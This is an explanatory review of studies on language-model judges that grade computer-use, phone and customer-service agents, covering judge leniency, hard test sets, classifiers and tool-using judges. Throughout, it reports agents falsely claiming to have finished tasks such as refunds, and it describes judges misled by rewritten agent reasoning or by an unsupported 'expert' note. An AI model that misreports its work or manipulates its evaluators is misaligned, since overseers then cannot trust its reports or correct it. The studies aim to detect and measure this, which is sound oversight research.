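On the full set, 23 of the 27 judges identified successful runs more reliably than failed ones. On average, they accepted 93% of successful runs and rejected 77% of failed ones. GPT-4o wrongly accepted about 180 runs and wrongly rejected about 14. GPT-5.2 was stricter, with about 45 wrong acceptances and 119 wrong rejections. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were the most accurate and came close to balancing the two kinds of error. Both date from spring 2026, so newer models may do better.

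Sun and colleagues pooled the judges' errors and found three wrong acceptances for every wrong rejection. The benchmark contains more failures than successes, but that imbalance alone would produce a ratio of only 1.3 to one. In two-thirds of all errors, the agent stopped short of the goal and the judge accepted the run, typically because the agent said it had finished. Many of these runs are false successes, like the refund that never reached the shop's database. In rarer cases, the agent acted on the wrong target, or something went wrong midway and left no trace on the final screens.

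The error analysis probably covers only some of the judges. The recalls of all 27 imply a ratio of more than four to one. Sun and colleagues also say that accepting an incomplete task is every judge's most common error, accounting for at least 48% of its mistakes. This can't be true of GPT-5.2, because only about a quarter of its errors are wrong acceptances of any kind.

### How the hard set lowers scores

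The hard set consists of 284 of the 1,019 trajectories, mostly ones the annotators had disagreed on. Its failed runs tend to look like completed tasks, and some of its successful runs reached the goal by a roundabout route. Senior reviewers re-examined 373 candidates, sent 89 back to the full set and corrected 18 labels. They deliberately raised the share of failures to 70%.

Leaving out the easy runs makes both kinds of error more likely. The larger share of failures also lowers a lenient judge's accuracy, but not its recall on successes or on failures. Claude Opus 4.8 was right on 69.7% of the hard set, no better than a judge that rejects every run. The hard set's labels are probably also less certain, because trained people found these runs difficult.

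The hard set therefore shows where a judge errs, but not how often it errs in ordinary use. GPT-4o caught only 34 of the 198 failures in the hard set. Its recall on the full set implies that it caught about 96% of the other 381 failures, compared with about 99% for Claude Opus 4.8. More than nine-tenths of GPT-4o's wrong acceptances came from the hard set. How lenient a judge appears depends heavily on how many of the agent's failures look like successes, and a test on obvious failures would make GPT-4o seem nearly as good as the best judge.

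### Whether the agent's account misleads the judge

Sun and colleagues tested what affects a verdict by changing one part of the input at a time and counting how many verdicts changed.

| Change | Verdicts that changed | Average loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the agent's reasoning and actions | 22.7% | 7.2 points |
| Remove only the reasoning | 11.6% | 1.8 points |
| Show fewer or different screenshots | 5–7% | under 0.5 points |
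| Rerun the same input with random sampling | 6–9% | almost none |

Changing the screenshots had no more effect on the verdicts than rerunning the judge. Sun and colleagues concluded that verdicts depend more on the agent's narrative than on the screen. They concluded that this explains the leniency, because a confident closing claim can fool a judge that relies on the narrative.

The first conclusion is plausible, but the comparison is uneven. The researchers tested removing all the text, but they kept the final screenshot in every version, and it may contain most of the visual evidence.

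The second conclusion doesn't follow from this test. The text contains facts that the last few screenshots may not show, such as what the agent typed into a web form 20 steps earlier. A judge that loses these facts will change some verdicts whether or not the text is misleading. Removing the text lowered accuracy, especially on web tasks, so the text helped more often than it hurt.

The same is true of the reasoning alone. Each changed verdict goes from right to wrong or from wrong to right, so if 11.6% changed and accuracy fell by 1.8 points, removing the reasoning made about 6.7% of verdicts wrong and corrected about 4.9%. Much of this could be ordinary variation between runs. A rise in failure recall after removing the reasoning would be better evidence that the account misleads, but the published results of this test are for accuracy.

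*Gaming the Judge* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which researchers rewrote the reasoning in web agents' trajectories but left the actions and screenshots unchanged. Judges wrongly accepted many of the altered trajectories, which shows that false reasoning alone can mislead them. Because the researchers manipulated the reasoning deliberately, the test doesn't show how often an ordinary agent's account misleads a judge.

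Judges sometimes accept an agent's false claim of success even when nobody has manipulated the agent's output. In a case from Lù and colleagues, an agent had to filter a list by an ID number. After several failed attempts, it wrote that it had succeeded, although the list was still unfiltered. The judge repeated the claim and marked the run as successful.

In another case, a user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent put the cereal in the cart, stopped, and told the user it had found the product. It didn't claim to have bought anything, but the judge wrote that it had "successfully identified and purchased" the cereal. The judge made up the purchase, so a more honest report from the agent would not have prevented the error.

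### Judges that don't see the agent's reasoning

In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected 931 human-labeled agent runs on emulated Android phones and tested six judging methods with each of five models. Their simplest method shows the judge the agent's actions and up to 48 screenshots from across the run, but not the agent's reasoning. This method was 90.9% accurate with Gemini 3 Flash and 90.8% with GPT-5-mini.

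On OSReward, these two models were 87.0% and 86.1% accurate. The phone tasks were shorter, and only 12 of the 931 runs had more than 48 screenshots, so the judge nearly always saw the whole run. Sun and colleagues also found that, among their hard cases, those on phones were the easiest to judge.

Both judges were still somewhat lenient. GPT-5-mini accepted 95.1% of successful runs and rejected 85.9% of failed ones, while Gemini accepted 96.3% and rejected 84.7%. The agent's reasoning can't have caused the wrong acceptances, because the judges never saw it, although the actions may have included a declaration that the task was complete. In a version with only three screenshots, adding the reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy from 87.3% to 88.9%, while Qwen2.5-VL-72B, another of the five models, stayed at 84.0%.

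Other methods made the same models much stricter or more lenient. One method, taken from an earlier benchmark, gives the judge only the last screenshot and a description of its elements. With this method, GPT-5-mini accepted 61.9% of successful runs and rejected 92.7% of failed ones. With the same screenshot but the instructions of the simplest method, which ask the judge to be neither too strict nor too lenient, it accepted 82.1% of successful runs. Under one method, Qwen2.5-VL-72B accepted 98.2% of successful runs but rejected only 59.8% of failed ones. Leniency therefore depends on the instructions and on what the judge is given, as well as on the model.

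### Successes that judges miss

Wang and colleagues examined runs that at least four of the five methods from earlier benchmarks had misjudged. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, there were 48 such runs, including 30 successes that it had rejected. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, there were 78, including 71 failures that it had accepted.

In one success that the judges missed, the agent created a subfolder and then moved to a different location. The judges failed the run because the subfolder was not visible on the final screen. In another, the agent added songs to a playing queue through a menu but never opened the queue, so no screenshot showed the songs in it. A third task said only "Start chatting in message." The agent opened a new conversation, which counted as success, but the judges expected it to send a message. A reasonable person could agree with the judges about what the user wanted.

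When judges wrongly accepted a run, they had often not checked one of the task's requirements. One agent, asked for the nearest parking lot, opened one from the search results, and no judge checked whether another was closer. Another agent typed a note with the right name and text but never saved it. The judges saw the text in the editor and passed the run, although the file did not exist.

*WindowsWorld* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, reports similar errors in both directions. Its judge accepted actions that seemed to have worked when another window hid the real result, and rejected results that had appeared only briefly. Its agreement with two human annotators was otherwise high, with a statistic of 0.83 out of a possible 1. When the screen doesn't show the outcome, a judge has to assume one, and that assumption makes it lenient or strict.

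Wang and colleagues also checked for family preference by comparing two judges' leniency toward a related agent with that of unrelated judges. Across all six methods, the Qwen judge was 8.8 points less likely to accept its own family's failures than this comparison would predict. GPT-5-mini showed no clear difference overall. With the simplest method, it favored its own family's failures by 11 points, but that estimate comes from 56 failed runs and has a 95% interval of 0.8 to 21 points.

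The researchers then trained a phone agent with different judges supplying the reward, to see whether wrong acceptances do more damage than wrong rejections. GPT-5.2 and Qwen2.5-VL-72B were equally accurate on these tasks, at 88.8%, but GPT-5.2 was stricter. On easy tasks, the agent trained with GPT-5.2 reached a peak success rate of 42.6%, compared with 39.9% for the one trained with Qwen. At the end of training, both agents succeeded on 25.9% of the full set of tasks. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that wrong acceptances do more damage in training.

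### More reasoning, more votes and better design

In the tests by Sun and colleagues, more reasoning helped weaker judges most, raising the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B by 2.8 points and that of Claude Opus 4.6, already near 90%, by 0.4. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025) likewise reports that judges from more than 13 model families approved too many runs and that extra computation did not fix this. Having the judge set out its own expectations before evaluating the run helped more, improving the detection of failures by 25 points. This may work because the judge forms a standard before the agent's account can influence it.

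On OSReward, a majority vote of the three best judges was only about one point more accurate than the best judge alone, and it cost several times as much. The gain was small because the judges tended to be wrong about the same runs. At least one judge in the pool was right 99% of the time, but that figure is a poor guide to how accurate a practical combination could be. There are only two possible verdicts, so a pool with both strict and lenient judges will nearly always include one that gives the right verdict.

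Votes are more useful for adjusting strictness. Wang and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to run all six of the phone study's methods. Requiring three votes to accept a run gave a success recall of 93.3% and a precision of 90.0%. Requiring five raised precision to 95.1% but cut success recall to 67.4%.

Evidence conflicts on whether a more elaborate judge is worth building. Wang and colleagues found that no purpose-built method was significantly more accurate than their simple one, whichever model was used. However, *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes a redesigned judge with a near-zero rate of wrong acceptances, compared with at least 22% and 45% for two earlier judges. It agreed with people as often as people agreed with one another. Giving the earlier judges the same underlying model improved them only modestly, so the design mattered more than the model.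 Complexity may not help in itself, but some designs seem much better than others.

### OS-Shepherd

Sun and colleagues also trained their own judges, called OS-Shepherd, from two open Qwen3.5 models. Instead of using human labels, they had several strong judges assess each run and kept only the runs on which almost all the judges agreed. They trained the models on about 97,000 of these judgments, then used reinforcement learning on about 3,100 difficult runs, mostly false successes.

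Before training, the smaller, 9-billion-parameter model accepted 98.9% of successful runs in the full set and rejected 59.9% of failed ones. After training, it accepted 86.6% of successful runs and rejected 86.0% of failed ones. On the hard set, the share of failed runs it rejected rose from 14.1% to 57.6%, while the share of successful runs it accepted fell from 97.7% to 66.3%.

Much of this change came from the model becoming stricter, but it also became better at telling success from failure. Its balanced accuracy rose from 79.4% to 86.3% on the full set and from 55.9% to 61.9% on the hard set. The second stage contributed little to this improvement because it mainly reduced wrong acceptances while adding wrong rejections. The larger 35-billion-parameter model did only slightly better on the hard set, at 64.3%.

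The main advantage of OS-Shepherd, the smaller model, is that it can judge the whole benchmark for about $1.36, compared with $45 for GPT-5.5. However, it still accepts 42% of the failed runs in the hard set. The way Sun and colleagues chose the training data may limit further improvement. Their filter removes runs on which the judges disagree but keeps runs that all the judges misjudge in the same way, so OS-Shepherd learns those mistakes.

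### Inspecting the machine

Even with these changes, a judge can't see a file that the record doesn't show. In *VeriCUA*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested a judge that uses tools to inspect the machine after the agent has finished. The judge treats the agent's completion message as a claim to investigate and can't count a requirement as met based on that message alone.

The researchers compared the tool-using judge with an ordinary judge built on the same Gemini model. On AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks, the ordinary judge wrongly accepted 15.4% of failed runs and the tool-using judge 7.7%. On OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, the figures were 27.9% and 13.9%. The tool-using judge declined to decide on about a fifth of runs, and the researchers counted these as rejections, which may account for some of the improvement. But it was not simply stricter on AndroidWorld, because it also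 accepted more of the successful runs, 87.9% compared with 69.7%. On OSWorld it accepted fewer of them, 71.3% compared with 75.0%.

These results treat each benchmark's scripted check as the correct answer, but such scripts make mistakes. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. The agent had completed the task in 10.7% of them (14% on OSWorld), and the task was broken in another 4.7%. A judge that correctly accepts a run that was wrongly scored as a failure looks lenient when compared with the script. The audit did not cover runs that the scripts had passed, so it doesn't measure how often scripts accept failures.

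Scripts often fail because they are too literal. In the study by Lù and colleagues, the benchmarks' official checks accepted only 55.9% of the runs that experts considered successful. One agent correctly named Acadia as the national park closest to the largest city in Maine, but it answered in a full sentence, and the check accepted only the park's name.

Checks written by a model can have the same weakness. In *AgentProofBench* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, programs that a model wrote to test the outcome accepted 3.5% of failed states, compared with 31.7% when the model judged the outcome directly. But the programs accepted only 77.8% of valid outcomes, compared with 98.6% for direct judgments.

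## Customer-service agents that report actions they did not take

A judge of a customer-service run can accept an agent's claim to have issued a refund that never happened, even though the judge can read the whole conversation and every tool call and has no screenshots to interpret. Advani found in a June 2026 study that such false successes made up almost half of agents' failures on airline and retail tasks. Judges that read the full record could barely tell them from real successes.

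### How the benchmark checks a run

Advani used runs from tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks described in *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025). A language model plays a customer with a goal, such as changing a flight. The agent talks to the customer, follows a written policy, and calls tools that read or change a database. When an airline or retail conversation ends, a program compares the database with the state that the correct actions would have produced. It also checks whether the agent gave the customer any information the task required.

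In telecom tasks, the customer's phone has a fault, and the customer has tools too, 15 that change the phone's settings and 15 that read its state. Here the program checks only specific conditions, such as whether the phone has service.

Advani collected 9,876 runs by eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, from the benchmark's public leaderboard. The agents failed 1,730 of them. A program sorted these failures by searching each agent's last message for phrases from two lists. The first list contains claims of completion, such as "successfully", "has been" and "you're all set". The second contains admissions and handovers, such as "I cannot" and "transferring you to a human". A run counted as a false success if its last message matched only the first list, and as an honest failure if it matched only the second. Runs that matched both lists or neither counted as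 unclear.

| Tasks | Runs | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 20% |

The paper's text gives 48% for retail instead of 47%.

Human checkers reviewed 200 of the labels, half false successes and half honest failures. They read each full run and chose a category before seeing the program's label, which they agreed with 91.5% of the time. This confirms that the phrase lists usually captured how the agent ended the conversation, but not that the run had really failed, which the labels take from the benchmark. The check also left out the 361 unclear runs, some of which may be false successes.

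The false-success label also covers runs in which the agent did some of the work. If a customer asks for two changes to a booking and the agent makes only one, then writes "Your reservation has been updated," the run counts as a false success even though the statement is partly true. The 45–48% therefore includes work that the agent did badly or left half done, which a supervisor would also want to catch.

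Most of the claims of success that a supervisor sees are true. If every successful run also ended with a claim of completion, 616 of 8,762 claims (7%) were false. The false share was about 11% for airline tasks, 12% for retail and 0.4% for telecom.

### When the answer key is wrong

Some of the claims that Advani counted as false may have been true. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) audited the original tau-bench's airline and retail tasks, which tau2-bench carried over, and found errors in the answer keys. In one retail task, the key specified exchanging an item for an identical one, which the shop's policy forbids. If an agent followed the policy, exchanged the item for a different one and told the customer, it would fail the database check, and its accurate report would count as a false success.

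Cuadron and colleagues estimated that such errors limited scores to about 70% on airline tasks and 92% on retail tasks. The airline limit can't have fully applied to the runs that Advani collected, because agents succeeded in 78% of them. But Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) found in *J-tau* that about 10% of the airline and retail tasks were unsolvable or had an answer that depended on chance. GPT-5.6 Sol passed the invalid airline tasks 28% of the time and the invalid retail tasks 58% of the time. If Advani's agents did about as well on these tasks, invalid tasks produced roughly a third of the airline failures and a fifth of the retail ones. The published rates of false success could therefore be noticeably too high.

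Others have dealt with the problem by dropping or repairing tasks. *Benchmark*, a Princeton page that compares agents, keeps only 26 of the original 50 airline tasks. Sierra's later release, *𝜏³-Bench*, corrected wrong answers and ambiguous instructions.

### Differences between models and settings

False successes made up from 13% (GPT-5.2) to 79% (Qwen3-Max-Thinking) of a model's failures, with the two Claude models at about 30–35%. The Qwen model reasons before it replies, but Advani found that in its false successes it reasoned about why the action should have worked and didn't check whether it had. A model that seldom fails may produce few false successes even if they make up a high share of its failures.

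Rates of false claims vary just as widely elsewhere. In *RUIBench* (2026), where coding agents control robots, Claude Code claimed to have completed the task in 82.1% of its failed episodes, and Codex did so in 70.9%. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), another robot benchmark, three agent setups made false claims in only 15.0%, 34.2% and 26.8% of their failed attempts. *Experience Rot* (2026) tested agents whose experience of a tool was out of date, and they reported that the task was done in 347 of 348 failed runs. Agents also exaggerate how much of a review they have completed, according to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026).

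A stricter definition gives a much lower figure. In *VAmoS Bench*, Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven telephone agents for a fictional bank in 3,300 simulated calls. A judge compared the conversation with the tool calls and the database rows they returned, and marked 1,290 criteria as failed. The researchers found an explicit mismatch between what the agent said and what it did in only 27 of these failures (2.1%). In one, the agent told the caller that it had canceled a pending card replacement and ordered a new one, but it had only ordered the new one.

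Meyer and colleagues counted a mismatch only when the judge's written explanation described one, and many of their criteria concerned other matters, such as disclosing private data, so their method gives a low estimate of how often agents report actions they did not take. Advani counted every failed run that ended confidently, which gives a high estimate.

### Why telecom might be different

Only 15 of the 442 telecom failures were false successes, possibly because the customer can check the result. If the agent says the phone is fixed, the customer can read the phone's status and reply that it still has no signal. The agent then has to keep trying or admit that it can't help. If this explains the low rate, giving someone other than the agent access to the result could prevent many false reports.

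Advani presents this as a hypothesis, since only one of the three domains works this way and it has so few cases. The domains also differ in other ways. Barres and colleagues generated the telecom tasks with a program that verified a solution for each, so an agent is less likely to fail there for doing the right thing. The simulated customers also had an error rate of 16% in telecom, compared with 40% in retail. If a retail customer asks for the wrong item, the agent may carry out the request, report it truthfully and still fail the database check.

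The phrase lists are a less likely explanation for the lower telecom rate. They contain many expressions for refunds and bookings and could miss a claim such as "your data should work now". But even if every unclear telecom failure were a false success, the rate would be about 21%, less than half the rate for airline or retail tasks.

Researchers could isolate the effect of the customer's access by keeping the tasks the same. Tau2-bench already has a mode in which the agent operates the phone itself, without a customer. If false successes were much more common in that mode, the customer's checks would be a more convincing explanation.

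Some evidence suggests that checking helps when the agent does it. In one part of *Experience Rot*, agents began by using a tool in an outdated way in 281 runs. They read the result back in 97 of these runs and succeeded in 94 of those 97, but succeeded in only one of the other 184. The agents chose whether to check, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, but the gap is very large.

### Judges that read the whole record

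Advani gave five judges about 95 false successes and 105 true ones and asked whether the agent had completed the customer's task. Each judge output yes or no with a confidence level, which Advani converted into a score. The table gives the AUROC for separating the two groups, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| What the judge received | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini |
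|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.488 | 0.576 | 0.530 | 0.573 | 0.478 |
| Record without the last message | 0.521 | 0.640 | 0.534 | 0.551 | 0.554 |
| Full record and a checklist | 0.494 | 0.576 | 0.538 | 0.517 | 0.522 |
| Record without the agent's words | 0.545 | 0.605 | 0.479 | 0.545 | 0.550 |
| Full record, with instructions to go turn by turn | 0.458 | 0.590 | 0.500 | 0.535 | 0.513 |
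| Full record and the task specification | 0.529 | 0.632 | 0.528 | not tested | not tested |

No result is above 0.65. With groups of this size, each result has a margin of error of about 0.08, so most are consistent with guessing, and the differences are too small to rank the prompts. Wrong answer keys may also have lowered the scores.

The last row is the most surprising, because the specification listed the actions that the agent should have taken, and a careful reader could compare that list with the agent's tool calls. But the general instructions told every judge to reply with only a single line containing its verdict and confidence. The three judges that received the specification don't reason at length unless they write their reasoning in the reply or a developer turns on extended reasoning, so they probably had little opportunity to make the comparison. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini reason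 before they answer, but they did not receive the specification.

The evaluator that Zhang, Xu and Chen tested on retail runs did better, but the failed runs it judged probably included some in which the agent admitted failing, which makes them easier to recognize.

A judge of these conversations can also be far too strict. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, had a Mistral model judge 660 runs on the original tau-bench, and it called 99% of them failures. Only 64 of the runs had succeeded, so the judge was right about 90% of the time, but its AUROC was 0.433, below the 0.5 expected from chance. In most of the failed runs, the agent gave up and handed the customer to a person, but a successful run can end with the same kind of polite handover.

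### The effect of a confident ending

Three of Advani's judges, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3, rated runs that ended by claiming completion as more complete than runs that ended by admitting failure. The gap was 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Advani reports that it appeared whatever the real outcome. When judges compared a failed run that claimed success with a failed run that admitted failure, they rated the one that admitted failure as worse in 70% to 82% of pairs.

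This comparison can't show that the wording alone caused the gap, because an honest failure often contains other signs of trouble, such as a refused request or a transfer to a person. In a small follow-up test, Advani had GPT-4o rewrite the last message of honest failures so that the agent confidently claimed success, but left the tool calls unchanged. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o each changed their verdicts on 11 of 45 runs (24%). A false claim alone can therefore mislead a judge, but most verdicts didn't change.

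Removing the last message from the record improved the AUROC of four of the five judges, but by no more than 0.08, so confident endings explain only part of the judges' poor performance. The judges still performed close to chance when they had only the customer's requests and the tool calls with their results. Judges of computer-use agents also seem to rely heavily on the agent's account.

### A simple text classifier

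Advani also trained classifiers to recognize false successes from the words in a run. The simplest classifiers count words and two-word phrases, give more weight to those that are rare in other runs, and learn from labeled examples which ones indicate a false success. On tasks outside the training data, one version had an AUROC of 0.83 and another had 0.85. A much larger neural network did no better. The simple classifiers take about a thousandth of a second per run, compared with about four seconds for a judge.

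A company would use such a classifier to decide which runs a person should review. When it flagged 10% of runs, it found 72% of the false successes, while the best judge found 13%. In 1,000 runs with 70 false successes, the classifier would flag 100 runs, catching 50 of the false successes and missing the other 20. The remaining 50 flagged runs would be false alarms.

The 72% and 13% results are not directly comparable. The published recall and precision figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test set but almost half of the judge's. Even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of runs could have found only about 21% of the false successes in the judge's set. The judge still performs poorly after correcting for this difference. If false successes made up 7% of runs, a judge with the same error rates would flag about 8% of runs to find the same 13% of false successes,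 and only about one flag in ten would be correct.

The 72% is probably too optimistic as well. The classifier's results at flag rates of 5%, 10% and 20% imply an AUROC above 0.9. This is consistent with an easier test, in which the same tasks appeared in the training and test data and the AUROC was 0.94. On unfamiliar tasks the AUROC is 0.83, so the classifier would probably find fewer false successes.

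The labels may also give the classifier an unfair advantage. Advani selected false successes by their completion phrases, so every false success contains one, but a true success may end with only "You're welcome." The classifier can therefore gain accuracy just by recognizing completion phrases, and its most useful terms included "has been" and "successfully."

Advani tested for this problem. Removing the 30 most useful terms lowered the AUROC by only 0.001, and a classifier without access to the last message still scored 0.924. But the first test, and apparently the second, used the easier split, where a classifier can also learn which tasks agents tend to fail. A stricter test would limit the true successes to those that also end with a claim of completion.

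The classifier works less well when the setting changes. When Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, its AUROC was about 0.67 to 0.69. Adding 100 labeled examples of each kind from the new domain raised one version to 0.83 but lowered the other to 0.54. Naagarajan and Streif found a similar weakness in another text-based detector. Its AUROC fell from 0.805 to 0.547 when a different model played the customer for the same agent task.

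A classifier like this can be useful for screening if a person or program then checks the flagged runs against the database. If a program can easily look up every refund, a company doesn't need the classifier for refunds.

### What the AppWorld comparison measures

Advani repeated the study on AppWorld, where agents write code to carry out tasks in simulated versions of apps such as Amazon, Gmail and Spotify. A program decides whether a task succeeded by running handwritten tests on the final database (*ProST*, 2025). Some AppWorld agents also record "success" or "fail" in a database field when they finish, so Advani could label their claims without interpreting prose.

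Agents gave a report in 1,879 failed runs, and in 1,425 of those (75.8%) they reported success. This share excludes runs in which the agent stopped without reporting anything. If all of those runs failed, including them would lower the share to about 49%. About 71% of the agents' 2,014 reports of success were false. The agents used older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, so current agents may be much more accurate.

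For the judge test, Advani selected 100 false successes and 100 honest failures and showed three judges the sequence of calls the agent had made in each. The judges' best AUROC was 0.54, compared with 0.95 for a classifier trained on such sequences. Advani concluded that judges fail to detect false success here too.

The test doesn't support that conclusion, because the agent had failed in all 200 runs. The judges had to say whether the agent completed its task, and the correct answer was always no. A perfect judge would give every run the same score, and since ties count as half, its AUROC would be 0.5. GPT-4o's 0.54 is therefore close to what either a perfect judge or a guessing judge would get.

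The classifier instead learned to separate agents that reported success from agents that reported failure. One of its strongest signs of an honest failure was that the agent looked up the user's profile again after filing its report, which suggests that it had started over. This sign helps predict what an agent reported, but the classifier's task never required it to distinguish failed runs from successful ones.

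Claude Sonnet 4.5's AUROC was 0.37 when it received only the calls and 0.27 when it also received the task and a checklist. It was more confident that the honest failures had failed than that the false successes had, but it may still have correctly rejected most of the false successes. The AUROC doesn't show whether it did, so the share of runs that each judge accepted would have been more informative.

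AppWorld could support a proper test. The same agents correctly reported success in about 589 runs, and a judge could try to distinguish these from the runs with false reports. The judge would also need more than the sequence of calls, which shows that an agent placed an order but not what it ordered.

### Newer judges

The judges in Advani's tests date from 2024 and 2025, and the best models of late 2026 may do better. On the hard set of OSReward, Claude Opus 4.8 caught far more failed runs than the older GPT-4o. Agents have improved too. Claude Fable 5 completed 99.4% of telecom tasks, 90.7% of airline tasks and 84.5% of retail tasks on Yano and colleagues' corrected Japanese version of the benchmark. Better agents fail less often, but their remaining failures could be harder to detect.

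In *RUIBench*, a judge in a fresh context received only the final images that the robot's agent had already seen. It recognized 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. The agents had made most of these claims without looking at the scene again. The results suggest that the agents already had the evidence needed to catch many of their errors. However, the percentages cover only false claims, so a judge that rejected every claim would have scored 100%.

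## Judges with tools that are told the verdict in advance

Judges may be lenient because they can only read the work, and giving them tools usually helps. But a judge with tools can still abandon a correct verdict when somebody tells it the opposite. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) found that a single false sentence, presented as an expert's opinion, overturned up to 40% of a tool-using judge's correct verdicts, often after the judge had confirmed the facts itself.

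### What tools add

*Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the first tests of a tool-using judge. Three coding agents attempted 55 AI-development tasks with a total of 365 requirements. Three experts spent 86.5 hours judging the results and debating them until they agreed. A judge that could find and open the project's files matched the experts' consensus on 87% to 92% of requirements, depending on the coding agent, compared with 69% to 72% for a judge without those tools. The researchers had also given the tool-using judge a memory of its earlier verdicts, but they removed it because one wrong verdict tended to cause others.

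*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 516 trajectories from tasks involving web searches, files, databases and office software. For all but the web searches, it restored each environment to the state in which the agent had left it, so that the judge could inspect it. Tools raised GPT-5-mini's F1, a score out of 100 that combines precision and success recall, from 59.0 to 72.4, and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3. The starting scores were poor. On the file tasks, DeepSeek without tools scored 60, lower than the score of about 62 that a judge would have got by accepting everything.

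Tools did not always make judges less lenient. Averaged over the seven kinds of task, DeepSeek wrongly rejected 33% of good work without tools and 15% with them, but the share of bad work it wrongly accepted fell only from 38% to 34%. GPT-5-mini's rates of both errors fell by 11 to 13 percentage points. Even with tools, DeepSeek accepted about half of the failed file runs and 57% of the failed database runs.

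Most of these errors happened after the judge had inspected the evidence. On the file tasks, Shi and colleagues attributed 56% of DeepSeek's errors to misreading what a tool returned and 37% to bad reasoning from correct evidence. In one task, the agent had to move all files with duplicate content into a new folder, but it left one copy of each in place. The judge compared the files and recognized that the instruction, read strictly, required moving every copy, but it passed the run because the agent's reading was "defensible". The benchmark's check failed the run, though many people would agree with the judge.

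Newer judges do much better, though the choice of tools and how the judge uses them matter as much as having them. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) compared several judges built on GPT-5.6 Sol, using 2,586 human-labeled criteria from a personal assistant's work. The F1 for finding unmet criteria (on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.65 for a judge that read only the assistant's reply, 0.92 for Gandalf, an existing judge with tools, and 0.96 for Sauron, the paper's own judge. The 2024 design by Zhuge and colleagues scored 0.52 with the same model, lower than the judge that read only the reply, probably in part because they had built it for code.

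### A false note from an expert

Brown and colleagues tested four judges: Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the open models Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B. The judges assessed about 980 trajectories from five datasets. These were AJ-Bench's three sets of database, file and web-search tasks, Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks), and SWE-bench Verified (a human-checked selection of software repairs). The judges could read the full trajectory and use tools to investigate the result, for example by running code or querying a database.

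The researchers say the correct answers came from each dataset's automatic checks. For the web searches, however, Shi and colleagues report that human annotators supplied the labels.

Each judge assessed each trajectory three times without a note, and the majority result counted as its verdict. It then assessed the trajectory three more times with a note that contradicted that verdict. If the judge had passed the trajectory, the note said that a domain expert had reviewed it and "determined with confidence that the agent left some of the task's requirements UNMET". If the judge had failed it, the note said that the expert had found that the agent met every requirement. Neither version of the note gave any evidence.

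The main measure is

harmful flip rate = correct verdicts that become wrong with the note ÷ all correct verdicts without it

If a judge is right about 80 of 100 runs without the note and gets 20 of those 80 wrong with it, the rate is 25%. These are the rates, in percent:

| Judge | Databases | Files | Web search | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48 | 40 | 36 | 39 | 37 | 38 |
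| GPT-OSS-120B | 48 | 29 | 6 | 14 | 36 | 28 |
| Qwen3-235B | 77 | 57 | 14 | 33 | 12 | 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 | 10 | 27 | 18 | 3 | 11 |

The 40% in the paper's summary is the average of Opus's five rates. Qwen's 77% is higher but is based on only 47 verdicts. Without notes, Opus was the most accurate judge, at 76.3%, so a test of accuracy alone would have favored it, even though it was the easiest to mislead. A false note against each of its correct verdicts would lower its accuracy to 47.0%, the worst of the four, while Sonnet's would fall only from 74.7% to 66.8%.

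Some verdicts would have changed without a note, because judges don't always give the same verdict twice. The researchers did not run a second round without notes to count these changes, but they did test a much weaker note, in which a reviewer admitted to having only skimmed the run. It flipped 8% of correct verdicts, compared with 26% for the expert's note, so chance is unlikely to explain most of the effect.

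The two Claude judges changed correct verdicts more often in runs where they had investigated for longer, but the correlations are weak (0.21 and 0.23) and don't show that investigating makes a judge easier to mislead. Ambiguous runs probably take longer to investigate and are also easier to judge either way. A judge may also keep investigating because the note contradicts what it has found. For the two open models, the correlation was negative.

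### How the judges reached the wrong verdict

Brown and colleagues had three language models classify each harmful flip as one of three types by comparing it with the same judge's run without the note.

The first is deference, which the paper calls over-trust. The judge investigates and reaches the right conclusion, but then adopts the note's verdict instead. In one case, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. The judge confirmed that all 200 were there with the correct details and wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success. It then failed the run, writing "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence."

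In the second type, the judge invents support for the note. One judge confirmed that an agent had correctly sorted nine files by size. It then supposed that the real test would check a different folder, although it had just inspected the right one.

In the third, the judge stops checking early. An agent that had to analyze a database of about 300,000 employees instead analyzed a table of 12 employees it had made up. Without a note, the judge counted the records in the real tables, discovered the substitution and rated the work 25% complete. When the note said the work was complete, the judge made 11 tool calls instead of 30, never queried the real tables, and gave a rating of 95%.

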